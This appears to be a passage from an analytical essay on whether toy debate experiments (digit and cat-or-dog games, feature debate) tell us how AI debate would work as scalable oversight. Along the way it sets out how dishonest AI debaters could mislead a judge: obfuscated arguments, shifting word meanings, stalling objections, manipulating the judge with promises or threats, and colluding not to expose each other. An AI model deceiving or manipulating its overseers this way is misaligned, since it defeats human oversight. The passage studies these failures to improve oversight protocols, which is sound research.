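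With six pixels and precommitment, the honest agent failed on about 11% of the digits. This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues, which assumes optimal play, a judge chosen to suit the problem and enough steps to settle it. In the digit game, the search only approximated optimal play, the judge was whatever network training produced, and the game stopped after six pixels whether or not they were enough to settle the answer.

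A bolder claim is that whenever agents play perfectly and cannot fake evidence, debate raises the accuracy of any judge who beats chance on random evidence. A picture game small enough to search exhaustively meets these conditions. If debate lowered the judge's accuracy in that game, the claim would be false, even if pictures have little in common with proofs.

Irving and colleagues infer from their theorem that above some threshold of judge performance, almost nothing limits debate except the agents' capacity. They ask whether people are above that threshold but do not say where it is. A defender of debate could therefore blame any failure in a picture game on a judge who falls below it. Such a game can count as a test only if experimenters fix the threshold in advance.

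### The extrapolator's circle

Conclusions about which protocol will work better on real questions, and by how much, depend on how closely the substitute task resembles those questions. Biologists face the same problem when they use animals to learn about people. *Causal Disanalogy I* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996) examines the standard view that animals are causal analogue models of human biology, meaning that what causes a condition in the animal also causes it in people. To justify such a model, researchers have to know that the relevant causes are alike in animals and people.

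The philosopher Daniel Steel named the resulting difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Suppose a substance X causes cancer Y in rats through an intermediate process Z. To apply this to people, a researcher would want to know that X leads to Z in people and that Z leads to Y. But a researcher who knew both would already know that X causes Y in people, and wouldn't need the rat study.

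In oversight experiments, the circle leads back to Irving and Askell's dilemma of the missing answer key. The most direct way to show that the picture is a good substitute would be to compare how often debate finds the truth on the picture and on real questions, but that comparison requires an answer key for the real questions.

One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless someone has a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this assumption is easiest to justify where people know least, because they know of no differences that would count against it. It would be easy to justify for debates between systems far more capable than any person, because nobody has ever seen one.

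### Steel's reply

Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing, which compares the substitute and the target only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice. Deliberately exposing people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how rats, mice and people break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. The researchers concluded that rats were the better model for people, without tracing the whole process by which aflatoxins cause cancer in humans.

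Comparing the substitute with the target is especially useful at a late stage that every effect must pass through. If they agree there, any earlier differences between them have not mattered.

A debate also has stages: the agents choose what to show, the judge interprets it and weighs the two sides, and the verdict rewards one of the agents. Researchers can study much of this without knowing the answer to the target problem. They can show people the same six pixels as the network and see whether the errors match. They can ask the mathematician to explain each passage in her own words, or repeat the debate with the speakers in reverse order and see whether her verdict changes. Irving and colleagues suggest showing the same debate to a person and to a model trained to predict human verdicts. This measures how well the model can replace the person, even if nobody knows the right answer.

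These checks bear on premises 2, 3 and 4. But everything must pass through the verdict, and what matters there is whether the verdict favours the true answer. Researchers can't observe this in oversight, so Steel's method is least helpful at the stage where it should be most powerful.

Khosrowi has a related objection. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison and developed liver cancer, and the question was whether aflatoxin or hepatitis B had caused it. He calls this attributive extrapolation. A government that wants to know whether free mosquito nets will reduce malaria in a region that has never had them needs predictive extrapolation, because the effect has not happened yet. No statistics from the region can show whether people will hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing.

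Oversight is also predictive, but its predictions are harder to check because the true answer to an open question is still unknown after the debate, whereas the government can hand out nets and count infections afterwards. Some answers become known later. If two agents had debated OpenAI's 722 manuscripts before publication, the three withdrawals would now provide a few of the correct answers. But the errors that people find within a day may be the ones that a judge would have found most easily.

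Khosrowi recommends testing parts of the process separately. Researchers could try the insecticide on mosquitoes from the region and ask residents what they would do with a free net, though residents may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour. The checks on human judges also test parts separately, so they could miss failures that arise from a combination of parts. For example, a mathematician who understands every passage on its own may go wrong when a liar chooses three passages for their joint effect.

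An imperfect animal model can sometimes set a minimum for the danger to people. Trott reports that aflatoxin left fewer marks on DNA in rats than in human cells, which suggests that it is at least as dangerous to people as to rats. A picture game could set a minimum for the benefit of debate only if every difference between the game and the real question put the honest agent at a disadvantage in the game. That seems unlikely, because the honest agent is hurt by being unable to explain anything but helped by having an opponent that cannot fake anything.

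Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it acts on. In one of his examples, irrigation let a Malaysian village harvest rice twice a year. At first nearly everyone was better off. But two harvests required speed, so landowners rented machines and stopped hiring their poorer neighbours. Training on verdicts could change debaters in a similar way, because it rewards whatever convinces the judge. Picture games partly avoid this problem, because their agents search for the best play against the judge from the start.

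### Guala's demand for a target

*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* rates comparative process tracing the best analysis of extrapolation in the literature, but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without it. Guala's earlier account begins with a common complaint about laboratory experiments in economics, that real economies do not work that way. He thinks nobody can answer the complaint until the critic names a particular target and a particular mistake. "Do picture experiments apply to scalable oversight?" is too vague for the same reason. Researchers could instead investigate whether a difference between pixels and passages would make picture experiments overstate how well debate works for a mathematician with an hour to judge a proof.

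Guala allows the experiment and the target to differ, but he wants researchers to check whether each known difference would produce an error. He adapts Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test for this purpose. An experiment tests a hypothesis H severely if H implies some observation O, and O would be very improbable if H were false.

The digit game is a weak test of whether debate would help the mathematician. Debate might well improve a digit judge even if it wouldn't help with proofs, because informed agents may simply pick more useful pixels than chance does. Researchers could make the test stricter by removing the differences between the two cases one at a time. They could replace the network judge with a person, let the agents misdescribe what they reveal, and then give the judge all the material but too little skill to assess it. If the gain vanished at one of these steps, they would have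 found a difference that matters. If it survived them all, it would be hard to explain unless debate also works for people who judge proofs. The answer key would remain as a difference, because researchers need it to score the result.

Guala and Mittone (2005), in *Experiments in economics*, argue that many experiments contribute to a library of robust phenomena, which others can apply case by case. Such experiments don't need a target from the outset. The benefit of precommitment could be one entry in such a library. However, *External validity and libraries of phenomena* calls Guala's views on external validity unjustified and warns that they could substantially undermine experimental economics if economists widely adopted them.

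The philosopher Julian Reiss objects to dividing validity into internal and external because he thinks it encourages the false belief that researchers must establish a claim in an experimental model before they can support it for the target. If he is right, evidence about oversight can also come from settings where nobody has run an experiment. Irving and colleagues mention the courts, where experts explain technical details to juries who know nothing about the field. A study of when juries reach the truth could support or undermine premise 3 without using pictures, although in many trials, too, nobody knows the right answer.

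## Whether pixels relate to a picture as arguments relate to an answer

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) offers a way to examine premise 1. It turns the digit game, which Kovařík also helped replicate in 2019, into a mathematical model called feature debate, in which one can calculate which answers win. Whether the truth wins depends on how the answer depends on the parts, and digits and proofs differ in this respect.

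### Feature debate

The model has the following parts:

- A world is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. For a digit, the features are the brightness values of the pixels.
- A question is a function f that gives the true answer for every world, again as a number between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 or 0.
- Both agents see the whole world. At the same moment, each names an answer, a₁ or a₂.
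- Chance decides who starts. The agents then take turns revealing one feature each, until each has revealed N.
- The judge knows how common each possible world is. The judge's final belief, f̂, is the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, with common worlds counting for more. Statisticians call this the posterior mean.
- The first agent receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and the second agent loses the same amount, so the agent whose answer is closer to the judge's belief wins.

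This judge reasons perfectly except that it treats the revealed features as randomly selected and does not account for why an agent chose to show them rather than others. The digit judge has the same limitation because it was trained on randomly selected pixels.

To find the best answers, suppose that one agent wants to push the judge's belief up and the other wants to push it down. If each reveals one feature and the agent pushing up goes first, the belief ends at

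f̂↑↓ = maxᵢ minⱼ f̂(wᵢ, wⱼ)

and if the agent pushing down goes first, it ends at

f̂↓↑ = minᵢ maxⱼ f̂(wᵢ, wⱼ).

Longer debates add more alternating maxima and minima. The first value is never higher than the second, because the last agent to move can react to everything before it. Kovařík and Carey prove that an agent's best answers are exactly those between these two values. Averaged over both orders of play, an agent loses half the distance between its answer and this interval. All answers inside the interval are equally good for the agent, so the debate's error can be as large as the distance from the truth to the farther end.

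If f depends on at most N features, either agent can reveal all of them on its own, whatever its opponent does, so both ends of the interval equal the true answer. This guarantee fails once f depends on N + 1 features. For some questions the error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and for others it is 1/2 on average.

### A question on which two out of three facts are worthless

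Suppose the first three features are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and f is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each agent may reveal two features. All three features are actually 1, so the true answer is 1.

| What the judge has seen | Possible values of the three bits | Of these, with odd parity | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
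| w₁ = 1 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1, w₃ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge has time for four features and needs only three, but each agent chooses two of the four. The honest agent can show two of the three bits. Its opponent, which has no interest in helping, spends both turns on features irrelevant to the question, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2. If one agent has answered 1 and the other 0, both answers are equally far from that belief and a coin toss decides the winner. An answer of 1/2 would beat either of them, so it is the only optimal answer, even though it is wrong in every possible world.

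With a hundred bits, the judge could see any 99 and still know nothing about whether the number of ones is odd. Some steps in mathematics work like this. The sign of the last term in a long calculation can depend on whether the number of sign changes is odd, so someone who has checked every line but one may still not know the sign.

Information about a digit is spread over many pixels, and a judge can do without most of them. The 2018 judge did far better than chance when shown only a few random pixels, which would have been impossible if a digit's identity depended on its pixels the way the parity of a bit string depends on its bits.

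### Evidence that adds up

Kovařík and Carey also study questions where the judge wants to know whether a hidden fact X is 1 or 0, and each feature is a separate piece of evidence, independent of the others once X is fixed. They suggest this independence is a fair approximation when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car, and a very good one when the evidence consists of questionnaires from unconnected people.

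In this case, the evidence adds up if one measures belief in log-odds, the logarithm of P(X = 1) / P(X = 0). Revealing feature j always shifts the log-odds by the same amount,

evⱼ = log [ P(wⱼ | X = 1) / P(wⱼ | X = 0) ],

no matter what the judge has seen before. Each agent shows the strongest pieces on its own side, the order of play makes no difference, and the interval of best answers shrinks to one point. A judge could even stop some debates early. If the agents reveal their strongest evidence first, and the losing agent's latest piece moved the log-odds by 0.4, its two remaining turns can move them by at most 0.8. When that isn't enough to change the winner, the rest of the debate is unnecessary.

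However, the single best answer can still be far from the truth. The judge compares only the N best pieces of evidence on each side, while the true answer depends on all the evidence. In log-odds, the error is the difference between the two agents' unused evidence when the debate ends.

Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, of which 60 each favour the truth by 3 to 2 and 40 each favour a lie by 3 to 2. Anyone who saw them all would be more than 99.9% sure of the truth. But if an honest agent and a liar each show the judge two pixels, the evidence cancels out and the judge is left undecided. A judge who instead saw four random pixels, and tossed a coin to break ties, would be right about 65% of the time, so debate would do worse than showing pixels at random.

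Redundancy is therefore not enough, because the honest agent also needs stronger individual pieces of evidence than the liar has. If the picture contained two pixels that each favoured the truth by 4 to 1, the judge would end up about 88% sure of the truth. Irving and colleagues guessed that digits have this asymmetry, and their results fit the guess, but a real question may not have it. Suppose a hundred medical studies of similar quality split 60 for a drug and 40 against. If each agent could show only two of them, the judge could not tell which side had more support.

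The pixels of a digit also aren't independent. A second pixel from the same stroke adds little information to the first, while a curve at the bottom and a corner at the top may together rule out a digit that neither would rule out alone. The independent model is closer to the digit game than parity is, but its exact results don't apply to that game.

In another special case, the judge can take in only a little of each feature at a time, for example learning the city where someone lives before the address. Kovařík and Carey let an agent reveal one binary digit of a feature per turn, and assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on. Either agent can then narrow the answer down by itself. After six of its own turns, the judge can be off by at most 5/16 of L, and after 91 turns by less than a thousandth of L. The judge can therefore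 get an approximate answer long before knowing everything, as long as none of the later features is important. That condition isn't guaranteed for a proof, because the false step may be in a footnote.

### Conclusions that survive an error and conclusions that do not

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* measures the difference between the redundant questions and the fragile ones. Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. She states that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts on her side, the probability that she counted it wrongly is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. Ten such picks would expose her about 94% of the time.

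Now suppose Alice says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. If she is wrong about even one of them, the majority reverses, so Bob may have to check all 50.

The measure is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. For a claim with sensitivity ρ, Bob can choose his random checks so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of hitting a false part whenever the claim is false. ρ is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. It is n for a claim that is true only if all of its n parts are true, and also for the parity of n bits, since changing any one bit changes the answer.

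The difference grows quickly when arguments rest on other arguments. With d levels, Bob's chance of following a lie down to something a person can check is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels, that bound is 1 in 64 when ρ is 4, but 1 in 125,000 when ρ is 50. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* therefore makes Alice lose if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use people's answers to questions but no knowledge of how they reach them.

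*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives empirical science and legal arguments as sources of real questions that are robust in this sense, where many uncertain pieces of evidence add up to a conclusion. Its example is whether most of the literature supports the efficacy of a drug. Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. Plans are often like proofs. An evacuation plan may have good shelters, enough buses and trained drivers, and still fail because the only road crosses a bridge that can't carry a bus.

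| Question | How the answer depends on the parts | What a few random parts tell the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is this? | many pixels each give some evidence | a good deal |
| Do most studies support this drug, if two thirds of them do? | the majority survives many errors | something |
| Do most studies support it, if 50 out of 99 do? | one error reverses the majority | almost nothing |
| Is this 300-page proof sound? | every step must hold | almost nothing, unless they include the error |
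| Is the last term positive? | every sign change reverses the answer | nothing |

One project can raise both robust and fragile questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of an AI agent that does social science research. The question of whether the literature justifies one of the agent's modelling assumptions may be robust. But the question of whether the agent calculated hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and reported the most surprising one is fragile, because that single choice can make the published result worthless.

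Premise 1 is therefore reasonable for some questions and false for others. A picture game is a fair model of a debate about a large body of evidence if the most convincing individual pieces support the truth, but a poor model of a debate about a proof, plan or computer program that may contain one serious error.

### Finding one false step

In one respect, debate suits fragile questions particularly well, so it would be wrong to conclude that it does better on robust questions and worse on fragile ones. For example, a ten-step proof is correct only if every step is correct. If one step is false, the honest agent reveals it, and the judge's belief that the proof is correct drops to 0 at once. A judge who read steps at random might take a long time to reach the false one.

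The difficulty arises when the proof is sound. Suppose the judge thinks each step is as likely to be right as wrong, and each agent may reveal five. If the honest agent shows five correct steps and its opponent shows irrelevant facts, the judge ends up giving the proof a 1/32 chance of being sound. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer case than the other.

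This failure comes more from how the judge works than from the question. A mathematician would notice that the critic had read the whole proof, had five chances to name a false step, and talked about something else. She could reasonably conclude that the proof had no false step. Debate relies on this inference when it replaces a whole tree of arguments with one branch. The judge in the 2018 digit game treated every reveal as random and couldn't learn anything from a critic's failure to find a false step, so the game never tested the inference that would make debate work for proofs.

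The inference fails in the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes a version in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the flaws are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical example. A number x is the product of two very large primes, but a dishonest agent claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor of x. Both agents can quickly test whether x is prime and learn that it isn't, but finding a factor may be infeasible for them. The honest agent therefore can't say which interval to examine, and its failure to identify the flaw looks the same as that of a critic who has no case.

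No agent in the digit game is in this position, because a longer search would find any good pixel it has missed. Picture games therefore leave out one of the main obstacles to debate on fragile questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to the problem by asking for arguments with more redundancy. In their protocol, an agent that has written a program must supply enough reliable tests to show that the program is probably correct, even if no single test proves it. An agent whose argument depends on one uncertain step loses, even when the argument is right. The drawback is that this rule rejects some correct answers for which nobody can find a robust argument.

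### Confusing the judge and wasting time

Some failures in feature debate have clear counterparts in ordinary arguments, such as a judge who agrees with whoever spoke last. In the earlier example of the parity of three bits, suppose that each bit is 1 in only one world out of a hundred. In the actual world all three are 1, and each agent may reveal one feature. Before the debate, the judge thinks it about 3% likely that the parity is odd. After seeing one bit that is 1, the judge expects the other two to be 0 and is 98% sure of odd. After seeing a second 1, the judge is 99% sure of even. The judge swings from one confident belief to the opposite one, even though every reveal is true and every update is correct.

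The agent with the last turn can produce either belief by showing another of the three bits or something irrelevant. The best answers range from about 0.03 to 0.98, and if the two agents name the ends of that range, the one who goes second wins by 0.95.

Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from this. If reversing the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, because the worst-case error is at least half the width of the interval. The test doesn't require an answer key, so researchers could also use it on real questions. But passing the test doesn't prove that a debate works. With three fair bits, the interval is a single point and the order makes no difference, yet the answer is still off by 1/2. A large order effect can also have other causes, such as weak search, which may explain much of the effect in the digit game.

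A dishonest agent can also stall. Kovařík and Carey add two features to a question, which act like a problem and its fix. The problem changes the answer only if the fix is absent. Both are so unlikely that the judge ignores them at first. When the dishonest agent reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer falls to 0, and the honest agent has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harder version, explaining away the problem takes k separate facts, so the honest agent needs k turns to answer one turn by the dishonest agent. With enough such problems, the judge runs out of patience before the honest agent has presented its case.

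For instance, a critic of the 300-page proof could point out that it cites a lemma from a retracted paper. The author may need several passages to show that the retraction concerned a different lemma, that someone has since proved the cited one again, and that the new proof covers this case. Pixels rarely allow an objection like this, because no single pixel of a 5 seems to rule out a 5 until other pixels are revealed. A digit game is therefore likely to underestimate how much damage stalling can do.

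### Claims about more than one pixel

Agents in feature debate can reveal individual features but can't make claims about several at once. Kovařík and Carey list this as a limitation of the model and think that high-level claims are probably critical to the success of debate. In their version of the cat-or-dog game, one agent says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other replies that it is a collar on a white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts itself or makes a claim so specific that the judge can test it on one pixel. Each claim commits the agent that makes it, and an agent that describes the actual picture should find it easier to stay consistent.

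High-level claims remove the difficulty with parity. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which one agent writes down every intermediate result of a calculation and the other points to one alleged mistake. If three bits w₁, w₂ and w₃ are all 1 and a liar wants the answer 0, the judge has to check only one step. The liar must first state the parity of w₁ and w₂. If it says 1, the honest agent points to that line, and the judge can see from the two bits that their parity is 0. If it says 0, it must then claim that combining 0 with w₃ = 1 gives 0, and the honest agent points to that line instead.

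If the calculation has n steps, the judge has to read about log₂ n bits to locate the alleged mistake, plus about three more to check it. For the parity of a million bits, that comes to a little over 20 bits, whereas in feature debate one agent would have to reveal all million. The failure on parity therefore comes from the restricted language of feature debate, not from a general weakness of debate. This estimate assumes agents of unlimited ability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether such short checks would still suffice with limited ones.

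The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate contains a more familiar case. One agent has written a large change to a computer program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library of code written by others. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can quickly check whether it does without understanding the rest of the program. The reviewer could not have reached this question by showing the judge a few lines of code, because it arose from a series of claims about what those lines do.

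The same kind of claim would help with the 60 studies for a drug and the 40 against it, because an agent could state the count and its opponent could challenge individual studies. In the 2018 digit game, an agent's only claim about the whole picture is the digit it names, so the judge has no chain of claims to check for contradictions.

### A model of some aspects of debate

Kovařík and Carey offer feature debate as a simple setting for investigating some aspects of debate, not as a faithful model, and they list several aspects it leaves out. A real judge may start with a mistaken view of which worlds are common. Agents may discover how to manipulate a judge, for instance with promises or threats, which work if the judge believes them. If the game is not strictly zero-sum, the agents may agree not to expose each other. An agent that expects to lose may complicate the debate to make the result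 more random, as weaker players sometimes do in Go.

This defence is fair, but it is stronger for some results than for others. Stalling doesn't depend on the restriction to single features, because an agent that can make high-level claims can still raise objections that are easy to make and hard to answer. The parity result does depend on that restriction, and the result about sound proofs depends on a judge who ignores the agents' motives. Applying a theorem about feature debate to a real question therefore requires checking which of the model's simplifications the proof relies on. The guarantee that either agent can reveal everything relevant is of little use for large questions, since debate is meant for cases where nobody could show the judge everything that matters.

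Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates have independent evidence, distracting arguments or features of steadily declining importance. To get a first indication for a particular question, researchers could give many judges different random excerpts from the same material and see how often they reach the same answer. If the judges agree much more often than chance, the material may be redundant like a picture of a digit, although they might also agree because they share a prejudice. If they can only guess from the excerpts, results from a picture game are unlikely to apply to that question.

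## Evidence that cannot be false and disputes about what it means

A liar in the digit game can choose a misleading pixel but cannot alter any. Irving and colleagues regard this limit as a condition for debate in general, and the earlier coin example shows why. While the coin stays hidden from the judge, the liar can match anything the honest debater adds. If either debater could uncover it, the debate would end at once.

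This rule covers the half of premise 2 about trusting the evidence. Many real questions, like the one about the 300-page proof, come with material that a judge can inspect directly. In experiments with a hidden text, a program can verify every quotation. Feature debate has the same rule, because its agents can reveal only true features. Other questions are more like the coin. If an AI agent says it ran a test last week and kept no record, a second agent that watched the test can only contradict it.

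The other half of the premise is that the judge and the agents agree on what the evidence means. Disputes about meaning appear only in games whose players can talk. The agents in the digit game can't speak, so the network's interpretation of a mask is final.

### One genuine pixel and many claims

In the cat-or-dog game, two players see a photograph and try to persuade a judge who can't see it. Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and recommended assigning the sides at random so that one player has to lie. The players can say anything and draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Any of this may be false. Each player may also reveal one pixel during the debate, and only the revealed pixels are certain to be genuine. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar game in which one word of a hidden Wikipedia page can be revealed.

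Irving and colleagues don't consider the one-pixel limit serious, even though a single pixel seems far too little to identify an animal, because a debater can also describe pixels without revealing them. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. Bob can see the photograph, so he knows whether she is lying. If she is, he reveals the pixel and wins. If he leaves it covered, he has in effect admitted that it is green. Alice can describe fifty pixels this way, and Bob wins if even one description is false. Irving and colleagues think the only real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to understand it.

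This threat depends on the judge as well as on Bob. If the judge excuses Alice's false claim about a colour as a mistake, Bob has already used his only pixel and cannot disprove anything she says about the rest of the photograph.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog. If he denied that the centre was green, Alice could reveal it and win, so he accepts the colour but says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

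Bob now has to make a claim about another part of the photograph. If he says the top is green, Alice reveals a pixel there and the judge sees fur. If he says it isn't, he must explain why the blade of grass stops abruptly, and his explanation will imply something about another part that Alice can test. The debate continues until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left.

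Revealing the centre of the rectangle would have been useless, since both players agreed that it was green. Alice's remark about how grass looks moved the debate forward, although no pixel can confirm it. The judge believes the remark because the judge has seen grass, and Bob would look foolish if he denied it. The genuine pixel can settle the debate only because Alice, Bob and the judge already agree on what it would mean.

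*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* has another example, about a puppy photographed against a brick wall. The honest player, Red, points out a long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. Red answers that the cat's head would then have to be where there are only bricks. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, and marks the spot, which is all one colour. Blue resigns before anyone reveals a pixel.

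### Informal wins

Irving and colleagues tried the game themselves. They found lying extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, and they report that the honest player usually won. They don't give the number of games or a win rate, and they left formal tests to future work.

The result may also have more to do with people than with debate. Irving and colleagues explain in the announcement that they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because detailed lies are hard to make up. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The liar would have to invent an ear, a tail and a background and check that they fit together, while the honest player would only have to look at the photograph.

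An AI system might not have this handicap, since it could work out a complete false picture before the debate began. Experimenters could remove much of the handicap for people by giving the liar a real photograph of the other animal to describe, as similar as possible to the hidden photograph. If the honest player still won most games, the result would be better evidence about debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* advises against running a full version of the experiment without more careful design, so the informal wins remain weak evidence.

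### When both players agree on every pixel

Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but a whisker is a thin line across many pixels, and a single white pixel could belong to a whisker, a pale hair or a reflection on dark fur. Alice can trace the line with a chain of tiny rectangles, and Bob can agree that every rectangle is white but insist that they are reflections. If the cat is black, he can point to a patch of its chest and call it a Labrador's nose. Both would be dark, so a pixel's colour can't show which it is.

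Eyes are easier to argue about. If Alice draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and Bob draws a square one, some pixels are inside only one of the boxes. The players have committed to different colours for each of those pixels, and either player can reveal one. This test also fails if the cat's pupils are wide open and therefore round.

A liar can also make each false statement only slightly wrong. Suppose Bob describes an imaginary dog whose picture differs slightly from the real photograph at every pixel. If he uses words such as "light grey", no single pixel will clearly show that he lied. The judge could require exact values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Then if Bob says 140 and the pixel is 132, everyone can see that his statement is false.

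Knowing a pixel's exact value does not help the judge when a player misdescribes what the pixel is part of. Suppose Bob reveals a pixel with the value 64 and says it is part of a pupil. Pupils are usually darker than that, but the pixel is not clearly too bright. Alice then reveals the pixel next to it, which has the value 8, and says the real pupil starts there. Both values are correct, so the judge has to decide what a pupil looks like.

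Exact values also take time to hear, and debate is meant for judges who don't have time to listen to a million of them. If they did, each player could dictate a whole picture, and the honest player could win by revealing one pixel that the liar got wrong.

Other disputes depend on facts that the photograph doesn't show. Dogs can't have a tortoiseshell coat, so an honest player who recognises one has strong evidence that the animal is a cat. But a judge who knows nothing about coats can't tell this fact from a rule that a liar made up, and the opponent can't refute a made-up rule by pointing to a pixel. If a liar arguing for a cat agrees that the animal has a colouring found only in dogs, a judge who knows about coats may work out who is lying before the players do.

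One remedy is to let the players teach the judge from sources. In the informal expert debates that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes, the debaters could point to a short piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia. A textbook could settle the question about coats in the same way. But this only works if someone has written the rule down, the judge trusts the source, and the players agree on how the rule applies to the case. There may be no textbook for the research questions where debate is most needed.

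Ambiguous pictures cause a different problem, which the rule that pixels are genuine does not help the judge solve. A drawing might show a wet animal with large, round pupils, pointed ears, a pink triangular nose and fur like a dog's. One player sincerely takes it for a cat and the other for a dog. They agree about every line of the drawing, so neither has a lie to expose.

The players could argue in probabilities instead. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters who combine several weak pieces of evidence should state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. *Debate update*, by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, explains why the scoring must also change. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to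 the actual outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time.

*Debate update* therefore recommends a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best average score for stating what they actually believe. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With this rule, the liar scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false. On average, the honest debater scores about 0.09 points more per debate.

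This kind of scoring still requires someone to establish whether the claim was true, which nobody can do for the ambiguous drawing. The best answer may be that nobody can tell from the drawing whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward agents that admit ignorance if they can defend the claim that nobody could know better. The cat-or-dog game doesn't allow this answer because it assigns one player to each animal.

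### Words the judge does not understand

Irving and colleagues consider disputes over inferences in a much harder setting, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that a certain lemma is the first mistake. Bob says it follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute until four statements are left:

1. Some forgetful functor has the free functor from sets to groups as its left adjoint.
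2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

The judge may not know what a functor is, but can see that the last statement follows from the others. If Alice accepts the first three and rejects the fourth, she loses. She also cannot avoid this by rejecting the earlier statements one after another, because she has already said where the *first* mistake is.

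This could resolve some disputes that evidence cannot settle. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also acknowledge that people often reason with concepts they cannot formalise. The judge can check the argument about functors by its form alone, but has no comparable procedure for deciding whether a dark patch looks like a nose.

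In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about such concepts among people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They had tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations, which is close to a picture game. They later settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because the solutions require concepts that confuse the judge. One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

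Judges were meant to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, but debates in free text did not work reliably even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters evaded questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered away from the weak part of their argument. Some divided the problem up in the wrong way and then reached the wrong answer using only statements that were true within that framework. A liar in the digit game also deceives with true evidence, but the honest agent there can only answer by revealing more pixels, whereas the honest side in a physics debate has to explain why the whole approach is wrong.

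Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter formats in which each round focuses on one claim from the round before. The liars then exploited vague wording. On the ice cube question, for example, a liar might say that the ice displaces less water because of the bubble. This is true if it means less than a solid cube of the same size would displace, but false if it means less than the water the ice will become, since floating ice displaces its own weight in water. The liar can use the false meaning to argue that the water level will rise, and switch to the true meaning when challenged.

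To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination. The experimenters save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. Since the copy has not seen the rest of the debate, it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If its answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the opponent can show both to the judge. AI systems are easy to copy, but when the debaters are people, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement can answer instead. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seems to help in practice.

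If both sides say that the pixel in row 10, column 12 has the value 200, they mean the same thing. An experiment that uses only pixels therefore can't show whether a protocol would stop liars from changing the meaning of their words.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination didn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem. Under the rules of the physics debates, a judge had to treat an argument as sound if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument.

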